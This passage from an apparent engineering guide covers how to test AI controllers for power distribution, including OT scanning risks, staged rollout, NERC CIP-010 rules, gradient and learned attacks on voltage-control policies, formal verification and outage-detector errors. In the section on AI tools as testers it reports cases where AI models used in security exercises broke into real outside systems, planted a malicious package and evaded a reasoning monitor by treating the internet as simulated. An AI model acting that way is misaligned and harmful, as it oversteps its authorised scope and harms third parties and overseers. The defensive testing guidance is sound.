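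The cases are more than 20 years old, and Duggan does not name the organizations. But the causes he gives still apply to old field devices. Their processors are slow, a scan can flood their network links, and their communications software may fail when it receives a message its programmers did not expect.

Passive monitoring avoids this by copying existing network traffic and sending nothing. It identifies only devices that communicate during the monitoring period, so it will miss a backup controller that stays silent for months. Testers can find such devices by reading the address tables in network switches and by following the cables. They can list a machine's exposed services by logging in to it instead of scanning it from outside.

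More recent advice is similar. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) suggests building an inventory from passive monitoring and visual inspection, then comparing it with lists of known flaws. If an active scan is necessary, the utility should schedule it for a planned outage where possible or run it on a copy of the system. The guide also warns that scans of a neighboring office network can reach OT by mistake, as happened at the gas utility. NIST began revising the guide in January 2026, according to its *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026).

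Even a careful test can go wrong, so the control room must know when one is under way. If the system can be run manually, Duggan advises having people present who can do so. Before testing a voltage controller, the utility should also confirm that conventional control is ready.

### From simulation to a live feeder

CISA recommends testing the AI first on infrastructure built for testing, where simple tests allow quick changes. More realistic tests follow, including some with real devices, before the AI moves to the production system for further testing. The guidance does not define how much testing is enough, so the criteria below are illustrative. The table splits testing on the production system into two stages.

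| Stage | What it can reveal | Criteria for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Errors in the broker's rules, command filter and fallback logic | No command outside the limits in a simulated year; every fallback trigger works |
| Virtual controllers | Wrong device addresses, number formats and timeouts | Every type of command and error message gets the expected response |
| Hardware in the loop | Firmware faults, real delays, behavior after a restart | Seven days without an unexplained fault; devices return to local control in 50 of 50 link failures |
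| Parallel operation without authority | Late or missing readings, strange proposals, extra work for operators | 30 days without a proposal that would have put the voltage out of range; fewer than one filter correction a day |
| Limited live use | How the real feeder responds | Four weeks with every voltage change within 0.002 p.u. of the prediction; a successful fallback each week |

**Virtual controllers**, which are software copies of field controllers, can expose faults that a simpler simulation misses. Suppose the DMS numbers a regulator's taps from −16 to +16, but the controller numbers the same positions from 1 to 33, with neutral at 17. The AI proposes tap +2, and the broker and command filter correctly accept it. The controller reads the command as position 2, which is 15 steps below neutral. If the voltage was 1.02 p.u. at neutral, it would fall to about 0.926 instead of rising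 to 1.0325.

**Hardware in the loop** means connecting real controllers to a simulated grid. A simulator calculates the feeder's voltage in real time and produces an electrical signal for the regulator's controller to measure. The controller decides whether to move the tap and sends its output to the simulator, which calculates the new voltage. Testers can cut power to the controller, delay its messages or scan it without affecting customers. They might find that the controller restarts with its factory settings, which leave the fallback timer off.

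This stage cannot reveal bad wiring at a substation or a weak radio link. The simulated feeder may also be inaccurate, so testing with real devices does not replace the earlier comparison of simulated and recorded voltages.

**Parallel operation** means running the AI on live readings and recording its proposals without carrying them out. If the AI proposes one tap step at 6 p.m. and conventional control leaves the tap alone, the AI may repeat the proposal every minute for half an hour. Counting these as 30 tap movements would make the AI look much worse than it is. Engineers should instead replay the readings in the simulator, where the first proposal takes effect.

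A clean month is also weaker evidence than it may seem. At one decision a minute, 30 days contain 43,200 decisions. If none is bad, a standard statistical rule puts the highest plausible failure rate, with 95% confidence, at about

3 / 43,200 = 1 in 14,400 decisions

which is one every ten days. The rule assumes that decisions are independent, but consecutive minutes on a feeder are very similar, so the true rate could be higher. And a month in spring does not test the controller on a winter evening. The utility should extend the parallel run into the seasons of highest demand and highest solar output, or keep the AI off in conditions it has not yet met.

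**Limited live use** could begin with one regulator on one feeder, on weekdays, with an operator watching. The utility might let the AI move the tap only one step either side of the approved position. It can then add nights, capacitor banks and more feeders, one at a time, so it can tell which change caused a problem. If a command gets past its limits or a fallback fails, the utility should revoke the AI's control and return it to testing with real devices on the simulated grid.

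### What CIP-010 requires

NERC's *CIP-010-4*, the version in force, requires vulnerability assessments for high- and medium-impact systems on the bulk grid. It also covers associated equipment, such as the firewalls that control access to those systems.

| When | Impact rating | What the utility must do |
|---|---|---|
| At least every 15 calendar months | High and medium | A paper or active assessment |
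| At least every 36 calendar months, where technically feasible | High | An active assessment, on a test system or on the production system in a way that minimizes harm |
| Before adding a new device | High | An active assessment of the device, except in emergencies or for a like-for-like replacement |
| After each assessment | High and medium | A record of the results and a plan to fix or reduce the weaknesses, with a planned completion date and the status of each action |

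Guidance in NERC's *CIP-010-3*, an earlier version of the standard, explains the difference between paper and active assessments. In a paper assessment, staff review network connections, the reason for each open service, security settings and any wireless networks. In an active assessment, they use tools to find devices, services, known flaws and wireless signals, and check that the real network matches the documented one.

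A medium-impact system therefore never needs an active assessment under this requirement. The earlier fleet of 40 sites could comply with a paper review every 15 months, even if nobody had ever tested whether its network separation worked. Most distribution equipment is exempt altogether. A utility should treat the intervals as a minimum and also assess the system before first letting the AI send commands.

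A successor, NERC's *CIP-010-5*, keeps both intervals and extends the assessments to hardware shared by several virtual machines. It also requires test systems to match production systems as closely as possible. The *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional organizations, gives the standard's start date as July 1, 2028, and says utilities may adopt it early.

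When a system cannot undergo an active assessment, the utility must currently apply for an exception. The successor standard lets the utility decide for itself and choose another protection. FERC approved the standard in Order No. 919 but worried that regulators would not know how often utilities used this option. It told NERC to set criteria for using the option and to require utilities to report when they do.

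### Ranking findings by what could happen to the grid

An assessment can produce hundreds of findings, and CIP-010 doesn't specify which to fix first. Many organizations use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. A published CVSS score usually reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and what the attack would do to the software, but it doesn't show whether that software controls a tap changer or displays a chart.

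A better order for grid equipment ranks findings by physical consequence. Those that could injure someone come first, then those that could cut off power or push the voltage out of range, then those that only expose data. Within each group, the utility should start with the flaws that are easiest to reach and use the severity score to break ties. NIST's guide says existing safety assessments can help determine a system's impact level. For an AI controller, the earlier list of worst commands and omissions gives much of the same information.

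Suppose an assessment finds two flaws. The first is in the command broker, which after a restart measures its two-step tap limit from the current position instead of the position an operator last approved, so the limit moves each time the tap moves. The vendor scores this flaw at a moderate 5.3 because it gives nobody new access and exposes no data. The second is in a dashboard that shows managers a read-only copy of feeder voltages. Anyone on the office network could exploit this flaw to take over the dashboard's server, and it scores 9.8.

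| | Command broker | Read-only dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 5.3 | 9.8 |
| What an attacker needs | The ability to falsify readings, and a broker that has restarted | Access to the office network |
| Worst physical result | Voltage of 1.0575 p.u. for every customer near the end of the feeder | None directly |
| What still protects the grid | The regulator's own voltage limiter, if it is on | The one-way gateway |
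| Response | Take tap control away from the AI today, and return it after a tested fix | Isolate the server today, and patch it within a week |

The voltage comes from the earlier false-reading attack. A working limit would allow only two tap steps, but this flaw lets all six through. At one step every ten minutes, the sixth comes 50 minutes after the first. The attacker does not have to break into the broker, because the AI sends the commands in response to the false readings. The broker flaw should therefore come first.

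The dashboard still needs prompt attention. According to NIST's guide, a low-impact system can affect a higher-impact one when they are closely connected. If the server stores a password for the jump host, or dispatchers use the dashboard to decide which line is dead, the dashboard's flaw could have physical consequences and might be more urgent than the broker's. Testers should check for such links before they accept the label "read-only".

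### AI tools as testers

An AI tool can read source code, firewall rules and component lists much faster than a person. Attackers can use similar tools, so they may soon find the same flaws the utility does. A utility that installs patches only at planned outages, perhaps months apart, needs a temporary measure it can apply within a day, such as blocking the affected service or returning the feeder to conventional control.

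Finding flaws faster also creates more work for the people who check them. If a tool reports 300 possible flaws and each takes two hours to check, one employee needs 600 hours, or 15 weeks, to check them all. Ranking the reports by physical consequence lets the employee check the most important ones in the first week.

AI models used for testing can also cause harm. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of their instructions listed the systems they were allowed to attack.

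In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. In another, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was real. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

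Misconfiguration is only one way a model can get out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI disclosed a case in which several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model then took unauthorized actions online.

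### Isolating a grid test bed

The same mistake is especially dangerous when the test bed runs a copy of the DMS, because the copy contains the addresses of real substations and perhaps working passwords. If someone plugs the test bed into the wrong network switch, an AI tester will find real regulators at the addresses listed in the copy. The utility should therefore replace the addresses, device names, passwords and keys in the copy before any AI tool uses it.

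The test bed should have no physical connection to the control network, the office network or the internet, and no wireless equipment. A firewall rule is a weaker barrier because someone can misconfigure it and a capable model may find a way through. Before each run, a person should try to reach outside addresses from inside the test bed and confirm that every attempt fails.

Many AI tools run on a vendor's servers, so they cannot work in an isolated test bed. The utility can instead run a downloadable model on its own hardware. It can also have an outside tool review selected code on a separate computer, and an employee can then manually run the tests the tool suggests. Network diagrams and equipment lists should stay with the utility.

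Clear instructions help but can't replace isolation. When Anthropic added signs that an attack was unauthorized, Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue it. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The tester's instructions should list the permitted targets and give it a way to stop. In one of the real incidents, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

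The utility also needs to record network traffic independently of the AI's account of its actions. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the tool to classify the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's first review, of about 141,000 test records, also missed a January incident that the company found only in August. A recorder on the test bed's network switch can raise an alarm at the first message to an address not on the permitted list, and cut the tester's connection before anyone reads the log.

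## Testing a voltage controller against false measurements

A policy can pass every software test and still choose harmful settings when its readings are false. To measure the harm, testers search for the false readings that lead the policy to its worst decision and apply that decision to a simulated feeder. They should test the policy alone first, then repeat the test with the measurement checks, command filter and fallback in place.

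### What the attacker can read and change

A claim that a controller "withstood false data" could describe an attacker who altered one meter by 0.001 p.u. Before the first run, testers should therefore write down:

- what the attacker can see, including whether they have a copy of the policy
- which readings they can alter, such as those from the 40 meters behind one gateway
- the bound, which is the most they can change any reading
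- how long the attack lasts

In a white-box test, the attacker has the policy file and can calculate how the policy responds to any change in its inputs. In a black-box test, the attacker can only try inputs and observe the outputs, or develop the attack on a similar policy. The white-box test is closer to the worst case. Few outsiders would have the file, but an insider at the vendor might.

Each time step of the test then runs as follows.

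1. A power-flow simulator calculates the true voltages.
2. The attack software alters the readings, within the bound.
3. The policy chooses settings from the altered readings.
4. The simulator applies those settings to the true feeder and calculates the new voltages.
5. The testers score the true voltages, the line losses and the device operations.

A tester can easily make the mistake of scoring the readings the policy received, which the attack may have made look normal, instead of the actual voltages. Counting violations alone is also too crude, because with an upper limit of 1.05 p.u., a voltage of 1.051 counts the same as 1.12. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) adds up how far each voltage lies outside its limits. Multiplying that sum by time also accounts for how long the violations last, so two buses at 1.06 p.u. for half an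 hour give 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01 p.u.-hours.

The score should also include line loading. When Zhang trained a policy with a heavier penalty on voltage violations, those violations fell by about two-thirds, but the average overload total nearly tripled.

### Searching with gradients

Random errors are a weak test because they mostly cancel out. Suppose a policy takes 123 voltage readings as input, and an error of 1 p.u. in any of them would change a measure of harm by 1, up or down. If each reading is wrong by 0.1 p.u. in a random direction, the total change is typically about √123 × 0.1, or 1.1. If every error is in the harmful direction, the total is 123 × 0.1, or 12.3.

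The gradient gives the harmful direction. Let s be the list of true readings and J(s) a measure of how harmful the policy's response to them would be. The gradient ∇J(s) shows how much J changes for a small increase in each reading. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates it once and moves every reading by the full bound δ:

s_false = s + δ · sign(∇J(s))

The sign function keeps only the direction, so each reading goes up or down by δ.

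Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

s_next = clip(s_now + α · sign(∇J(s_now)))

The clip function pulls back any reading that has moved more than δ from its true value.

Smaller steps help when the most harmful reading lies inside the bound. Suppose the true voltage is 1.02 p.u. and the bound δ is 0.1. The policy raises the voltage most when the reading is 0.96, but treats 0.92 as an outage and does nothing. FGSM goes straight to 0.92 and causes no harm. With steps of 0.0125, PGD reaches 0.9575 after five steps, where the gradient reverses, so it stays close to 0.96.

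### Searching without the policy file

A black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and then lowering each reading by the same small amount and comparing the results. With 123 readings, this takes 246 queries per step, or 4,920 for a 20-step attack. Zhang's black-box attack uses fewer queries by changing many readings at once in random directions. But each query returned the policy's own estimate of its future score, which a controller in service would probably not reveal.

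An attacker can also train a substitute policy and use it to develop the attack. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (Pan, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested this approach on entries from a contest to run a simulated transmission grid, though the attacker disconnected lines rather than falsifying readings. After training against one strong entry, the attacker cut the time another entry lasted before a blackout from 451 steps to 98. Training against a weak entry was much less effective. The researchers concluded that keeping a controller's code secret is not a sufficient defense.

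### Attacks on a 123-bus feeder

Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, ran both gradient attacks on a simulated voltage controller. They used the standard IEEE 123-bus feeder with 20 solar systems, and the controller also operated tap changers, capacitor banks and batteries. The controller was a double deep Q-network. Once an hour, it estimated the long-run score of each available action and chose the one with the highest score.

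The attacks changed only the voltage readings, by up to 0.1 p.u. each, and steered the policy toward the action it scored lowest. The projected gradient descent (PGD) attack took 20 steps of 0.0125 p.u. The test covered 50 simulated days, or 1,200 time steps, with load patterns not used in training.

| | True readings | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage violations | 650 | 3,000 | 5,437 |
| Violations per time step | 0.54 | 2.50 | 4.53 |
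| Average daily score (higher is better) | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 |
| Altered readings at the full 0.1 p.u. | None | 92.1% | 43.9% |

PGD caused far more voltage violations than FGSM, even though it moved fewer than half the readings by the full amount. But FGSM lowered the score more, and the score combines voltage, losses and device operations. A utility that looked only at the total would have wrongly concluded that FGSM was more dangerous for customers' voltage.

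### What adversarial training recovered

For adversarial training, Chung and Zhang let a new policy learn from true readings for the first 1,000 of its 9,000 training days, then added attacks with a probability of one half. They trained one policy against FGSM and another against PGD, and tested each policy against both attacks.

| Trained against | Tested against | Voltage violations | Average daily score | Device operations per time step |
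|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | FGSM | 0 | −9.43 | 7.58 |
| FGSM | PGD | 257 | −10.35 | 7.18 |
| PGD | FGSM | 0 | −9.16 | 8.69 |
| PGD | PGD | 0 | −8.49 | 6.24 |

Training against PGD, the stronger attack, also protected the policy against FGSM, but training against FGSM only partly protected it against PGD. The PGD-trained policy operated equipment about 40% more often under FGSM than under PGD, so the attack that most disrupts voltage may not cause the most equipment wear.

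The overall score on true readings improved slightly with adversarial training, from −7.11 to −6.88 with FGSM and −6.73 with PGD. But the paper does not report the trained policies' violations or device operations on true readings, so either could have worsened even though the overall score improved. The clear drawback was computing time, since PGD calculates 20 gradients for each attack.

The recovery is probably less impressive than it looks. The original policy was a weak controller, with 650 violations even without an attack, while the PGD-trained policy had none under attack. Some of the gain may therefore come from better training in general. Chung and Zhang suggest that the attacks made the policy explore more.

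Zero violations in 1,200 time steps is also limited evidence. By the statistical rule used earlier for parallel operation, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 3 / 1,200, or about 22 hours a year, which is more than the 12 hours allowed in the release checklist. This estimate applies only to attacks like those in the test.

A policy learns to withstand the kinds of false reading its developers include in training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Volt-VAR Optimization in Active Distribution System* (2024) treats uncertainty in the power injected at each bus as an attack on the policy's readings. A vendor could fairly call such a policy "adversarially trained", although its training may have covered only ordinary forecast errors. Buyers should ask which readings the vendor altered during training and by how much.

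### Whether simpler checks would reject these readings

The bound of 0.1 p.u. is as wide as the normal service range, from 0.95 to 1.05. A true voltage of 1.00 could appear as low as 0.90 or as high as 1.10. Chung and Zhang chose this bound to challenge the policy without creating unrealistic conditions, but they tested the policy without any checks on the measurements it received.

The range check described earlier would pass most of these readings. The rate check would catch a sudden jump of 0.1 but not a slow drift. If the policy acts only once an hour, an attacker has plenty of time to shift the readings gradually.

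Comparing neighboring meters is more promising. FGSM might raise one meter by 0.1 and lower the next by 0.1, which puts them about 0.2 apart when the true difference is 0.004. A residual test would probably flag such readings too, because FGSM picks changes that increase harm without checking whether the feeder could produce the resulting voltages.

A fair test should therefore repeat the attack at several bounds, such as 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1 p.u., to find where harm begins. It should also search for false readings that pass the checks. Adding Hc to the readings leaves the standard residual unchanged, so testers can search for the most harmful c using the gradient Hᵀ∇J(s), which takes little extra computation.

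### Attackers that learn

The gradient attacks above compute the false reading that does the most immediate harm. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can also learn when to attack and which controller mistakes cause problems later.

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested a policy that relieves overloaded lines on a simulated 14-bus grid by changing how they connect. It compared random faults, an estimated-gradient attack and a learned attacker. The random faults were missing or wrong values that lasted 30 minutes on average. Both attacks could alter readings by up to 10%.

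The gradient attack changed only 1.7 of the policy's decisions per 1,000 steps, fewer than random faults did (6 to 34, depending on how often they occurred). The learned attacker changed 53, and the grid ran for less than 30% of its normal time before failing. A utility that ran only the gradient attack would have concluded that the policy was robust. However, the learned attacker could also replace readings with zero or a huge number. A range check would reject those readings, so some of the attacker's advantage might disappear in practice.

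The 2021 contest tests by Pan and colleagues are an early example of the same approach. Without an attack, one winning entry kept a grid of 36 substations running for an average of 738 five-minute steps, or about two and a half days. It lasted 55 steps when an attacker cut lines at random, and 35 against a learned attacker. In a separate comparison, adversarial training raised its survival under the learned attack from 46 steps to 333, and it completed all 864 steps without an attack. But the researchers used the same learned attacker for training and testing, so the result does not show how the entry would handle a new attacker.

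Conventional controllers also need this kind of test, because the fallback depends on them. In *Learning to Attack Powergrids with DERs*, Veith, Wenninghoff and colleagues (2022) gave a learning attacker control of solar inverters at three points on a simulated medium-voltage grid. The attacker, which could measure only its own sites, learned to swing the inverters' reactive power up and down so that conventional controllers elsewhere overreacted and pushed the voltage out of range. The simulation used unusually large inverters and left out grid rules that, according to the paper, would have led the operator to disconnect the attacker after the first swing. The result therefore doesn't predict what would happen on a real feeder, but it is a reason to check that fallback settings do not amplify oscillations.

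### Attacks on cooperating controllers

Rafy and colleagues point out that one design for cooperating inverters implicitly assumes that neighboring controllers are honest. One false report can therefore affect several healthy devices, so tests should include cases where the tester takes over an entire controller, including everything it sends to its neighbors.

A test that scores only voltage can miss an attack in which a device avoids its share of the work. *Vulnerability of Distributed Inverter VAR Control in PV Distributed Energy System* (2022) simulated an inverter owner who cheats in a cooperative scheme. Normally, some inverters must absorb so much reactive power that they have no capacity left to sell solar power. The cheating inverter cut its share of reactive power to zero and could sell more solar power, while every voltage stayed within limits. Testers should therefore also record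 how much reactive power each device contributes.

### Attackers who know about the defense

A policy can also include a check for unfamiliar conditions. Zhang trained several versions of the component that estimates future scores and measured how much their estimates differed, since they tend to differ more in conditions unlike those in training. If the difference exceeds a threshold, conventional optimization takes over.

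On a simulated feeder with 907 buses, one threshold triggered the fallback to conventional control in 75.8% of test episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost of constraint violations in the critical cases. A looser threshold triggered it in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost. The protection came mostly from using conventional control most of the time. The tests concentrated on unusual conditions, so the fallback should trigger less often on ordinary days.

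On a realistic 20,000-volt network, disagreement generally rose as a white-box attack took more steps. But that attack did not try to keep disagreement low. An attacker who knows about the warning signal could search for readings that maximize

J(s) − λ · D(s)

where D is the disagreement and λ sets how much the attacker cares about avoiding the alarm. Testers should try several values of λ. They should also give the same false readings to the fallback, since conventional optimization can be misled by them too.

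An adaptive attacker can do more damage even when the detection rate is high. When Haider and colleagues tested their sensor shuffling against such an attacker, fewer than 2.6% of attacks escaped detection, but on the 14-bus grid the error in the recovered measurements rose from about 15% to 38%. Detection was also lower on test hardware, reaching 83.2% by the end of the session, compared with more than 92% in simulation.

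In *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants*, Algikar, Fenu and colleagues (2026) make small secret changes to the output of some solar and battery sites and check for the expected effect on voltage at others. They model an attacker who chooses a best response to the defense, and they vary how aggressive and stealthy the attacker is. They acknowledge that real attackers might go beyond the attacks they tested by replaying old data, coordinating across sites or learning to suppress the secret signal.

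| Study | Simulated grid | Hardware | Did the attacker adapt to the defense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Zhang | Standard 123-bus feeder | None | White-box attack on the policy, with no checks to evade |
| Zhang | Realistic 20,000-volt network; 907-bus feeder | None | Not to the warning signal |
| Tjhay and colleagues | 14-bus transmission grid | None | Learned against the policy, with no added defense |
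| Pan and colleagues | Transmission grids of up to 36 substations | None | Not after the policy was retrained |
| Veith and colleagues | Medium-voltage benchmark with weather data | None | Learned against fixed conventional controllers |
| Haider and colleagues | Transmission grids of 14 to 118 buses | Real-time simulator with one physical sensor | Yes, in simulation |
| Algikar and colleagues | 13- and 123-bus feeders | None | Only within the modeled attack types |

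None of these studies tested a learned voltage policy on a realistic feeder, with hardware, against an attacker who adapts to the full set of defenses. A utility has to run that test itself or pay someone else to do it.

### A test of the whole chain

The following protocol tests the exact controller release the utility plans to install. It runs in simulation first, then repeats the worst cases in the hardware-in-the-loop stage.

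1. **Record the baseline.** Run an unseen year with true readings, once with the AI and once with conventional control.
2. **Add random faults.** Remove, freeze or alter readings at random. Include runs with the same meters, bound and duration as the planned attacks.
3. **Attack the policy alone.** Use FGSM, then PGD from at least ten random starting points, then a learned attacker.
4. **Add the defenses one at a time.** Repeat the attacks with the measurement checks, then the broker and command filter, then the fallback.
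5. **Attack the complete chain.** Search again, and count only harm that gets past every defense. Include slow drift, replayed readings and attempts to trigger the fallback repeatedly.
6. **Remove each defense in turn.** This shows whether safety depends on a single part.

Adding the defenses can make a gradient attack fail even if a harmful reading could still pass them. A check that only accepts or rejects a reading doesn't measure how close the reading came to passing, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search stalls. For steps 4 to 6, testers should therefore also use a learned attacker or a trial-and-error search.

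Testers can use the random faults to check the search for attacks as well as the policy. If an optimized attack does no more harm than random errors of the same size, the search has probably failed, and testers should fix it before concluding that the policy is robust.

The pass criteria below are illustrative. They assume a regulator with a working voltage limiter and one independent meter that the attacker cannot alter.

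| Test | Criterion for passing |
|---|---|
| True readings for a year | No feeder out of range for more than 12 hours; no more than one false fallback a month on each feeder |
| Random faults for a year | No more than two extra hours out of range on any feeder |
| One false reading | No violation caused by the attack, at any bound up to 0.1 p.u. |
| False readings from every meter on one gateway | True voltage stays between 0.94 and 1.06 p.u. and returns to range within five minutes |
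| False readings from every meter except the independent one | The same voltage limits, and conventional control takes over within five minutes |
| Repeated false alarms | The feeder stays on conventional control and meets its normal voltage standard |
| Every attack | No more than 20 tap movements a day per regulator; losses no more than 2% above conventional control |
| Any one defense removed | No command exceeds a device's own limits |

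To support a claim of fewer than 12 hours of violations a year under a given attack, testers need about 2,190 independent attacked hours without a violation, because 3 / 2,190 of a year is 12 hours. They should spread these hours over different seasons, loads and switching arrangements.

If the release fails the test, developers can add the harmful readings to the training data. They should keep some attack types out of training and retest with those. Otherwise the policy may pass only because it learned to handle the examples from the first test.

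### Why passing does not prove safety

A search tries only a tiny share of the possible attacks. If an attacker can set each of ten readings to any of 20 values, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, combinations at a single time step. A computer that tested 1,000 a second would need more than 300 years. Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids most of that work by following the gradient, but it can stop at a combination that is more damaging than similar ones and miss a much more damaging one elsewhere.

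The result also depends on which attacks the testers assumed. A policy that withstands errors of 0.05 p.u. on 40 meters may fail if the attacker controls 41, or falsifies a battery's state of charge instead of a voltage. The simulator may also model the feeder inaccurately. A report of a pass should therefore state the attacks, bounds and conditions tested, and the worst voltage found.

### What formal verification can add

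Formal verification proves a statement for every input in a given range. A very small policy with two voltage readings shows how this works. Suppose it adds this much reactive power, in MVAr:

u = 20 · max(0, 1.00 − v₁) + 20 · max(0, 1.00 − v₂)

Both true voltages are 1.02 p.u., and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.03. The lowest reading is therefore 0.99, so each term is at most 20 × 0.01 = 0.2, and u is at most 0.4 MVAr. If each MVAr raises the voltage by 0.02 p.u., the voltage cannot go above 1.028. This limit holds for every combination of errors up to 0.03, without testing any of them. With errors of up to 0.1, u could reach 3.2 MVAr and the voltage 1.084, so the policy fails when errors can be that large.

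Neural networks are commonly built from units that compute max(0, x). Real policies have thousands of these units, and Chung and Zhang's had 2,048, in four hidden layers of 512. Bounding each unit separately is simple but soon gives bounds that are too loose, because it allows for two parts of the network both being at their worst at once, even if they always cancel out. A verifier can get tighter bounds by considering separately the cases where a unit is on (x is positive) and off, but each unit can double the number of cases. Good verifiers rule out most cases early, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using one of them for control systems.

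A proof about the policy's commands is not yet a proof about voltage, because the power-flow equations determine how those commands affect voltage. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) considers a network that predicts all the bus voltages directly, so a tester can check the limits with algebra, without a separate power-flow program. The predictions still have to be accurate for the real grid.

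Grid size remains the main obstacle to formal verification. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) reports that the computing burden rises significantly as a power system grows. For medium-sized grids, the paper therefore tests samples instead and adds the failures found to the training data. This is sensible, but it gives no guarantee for untested cases.

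Some guarantees are easier to get but cover less. *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales* (2023) calculates provable limits on a controller's expected total score when its readings are altered, and on the chance of a very poor score. A controller with a good expected score can still occasionally produce a dangerous voltage. *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) restricts the structure of each local controller so that repeated adjustments remain stable. This rules out some harmful oscillations, but a stable controller can still act on a false reading.

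For now, a utility will probably get the most from verifying small parts of the control system. It could prove that a single-regulator policy never proposes a higher tap when all its readings are above 1.04 p.u. It could also verify the command filter, which is conventional code with far fewer cases to check than the policy. A proof that the filter never passes a command beyond the tap, capacitor and inverter limits holds for any policy, including one with a backdoor. The utility must repeat any proof about the policy after every retraining, because it applies only to one exact model file.

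## Testing an outage detector against false and missing reports

An outage detector relies mostly on whether messages arrive, so an attacker can mislead it by blocking messages without altering any. Because outages are rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. Its tests therefore have to cover missing data and false alarms as well as false readings.

### Missed, invented and misplaced outages

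A detector can miss an outage, invent one, or put a real one in the wrong place.

| Error | Crews | Customers | FLISR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | Nobody goes | Wait until enough of them call | Leaves healthy sections without power |
| Invented | Drive to a street that has power | Elsewhere, wait longer for that crew | May open switches on a healthy line and cut off its customers |
| Misplaced | Patrol the wrong line | Wait while the crew searches | May close a switch that feeds the damaged section |

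A misplaced outage is the most dangerous of these when the detector feeds FLISR. Suppose a feeder runs from the substation through sections A, B and C, and an open switch links C to a neighboring feeder. A tree brings down the wire in B. FLISR should open the switches on both sides of B, supply A from the substation and supply C from the neighboring feeder. If the detector places the fault in A, FLISR isolates A and closes the switch to the neighboring feeder. Power then flows through C into B and reaches the fallen wire.

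The neighboring feeder's protection should detect the fault and disconnect, which blacks out that feeder's customers too. But a wire lying on dry ground may draw too little current for the protection to detect, in which case the wire stays live. Line crews test and ground a wire before they touch it, but passers-by do not.

### Five sources of evidence

Most detectors combine last-gasp messages, breaker status and customer calls with meter polling and, where the utility has them, line sensors. Polling a meter, which engineers often call pinging, means sending it a request to reply. Line sensors record the surge of current that flows toward a fault.

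None of these sources is complete, even in normal conditions. A meter user quoted by the IT company CGI says that about 65% of meters report a last gasp, though according to NEMA's *General Overview of Smart Meters*, enough messages usually arrive to show which customers are affected. *AMI and Reliability* (2020), by the meter manufacturer Landis+Gyr, cites estimates that only 20% to 25% of affected customers report an outage. A line failure may also trigger no last gasp from some meters, because a home with another source of power, or one on a meshed city network, can keep its supply, as *Distribution Grid Line Outage Identification with Unknown Pattern and Performance Guarantee* (2023) points out.

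| Source | In a storm | When communications fail | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-gasp messages | Collide, or lose the meters that relay them | Do not arrive | Forged or blocked |
| Meter polling | Slow, because thousands of requests queue up | No reply, which looks like an outage | False replies |
| Breaker status | Useful, but misses blown fuses | The last known status may stay on screen | False status |
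| Customer calls | Phone lines jam; at night people are asleep | Mobile phones may stop working | Automated false reports |
| Line sensors | Damage, or several faults at once | Readings arrive late or not at all | False fault signals |

A communications failure can also make the detector misplace an outage. Suppose a fuse blows and cuts off 40 meters, while a radio collector fails on the next street, where it serves 30 meters that still have power. All 70 meters stop reporting. The device that would cut off all of them if it opened is further upstream, so the detector places the outage there and the crew starts in the wrong place.

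*Advanced Metering Infrastructure-to-Outage Management System Use Case Exploration* (2014), a report by EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, found that contacting a meter is a poor way to tell a communications fault from a loss of power. It recommends giving the outage system a list of meters that had already been silent for days, so that the analysis leaves them out. This is sensible, but someone who can add meters to the list can hide the next outage at those meters, so the list needs the same protection as other settings.

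Every method also depends on knowing which meter is connected to which transformer. *Enabling Scalable Topology Inference in Distribution Systems via Constrained Multi-Source Inference* (2026) describes records of these connections as hard to keep reliable. Its method reconstructed the connections with over 95% accuracy on three real feeders with more than 8,000 meters. If the other 5% were all meters matched to the wrong transformer, about 400 meters would still be misplaced.

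### One utility's filters and their side effects

The Texas utility Oncor connected 2.9 million smart meters to its outage system in 2012. *Oncor Knows Outage Detection* (T&D World, 2012), written by an Oncor manager, gives settings that are old but unusually specific.

- A meter waits 40 seconds before it sends a last gasp. Breakers often reclose automatically after a fault, in case the branch has fallen clear, and 40 seconds is usually 10 seconds longer than the last attempt.
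- The meter system holds each outage message for another 2 minutes and 45 seconds, in case the power returns.
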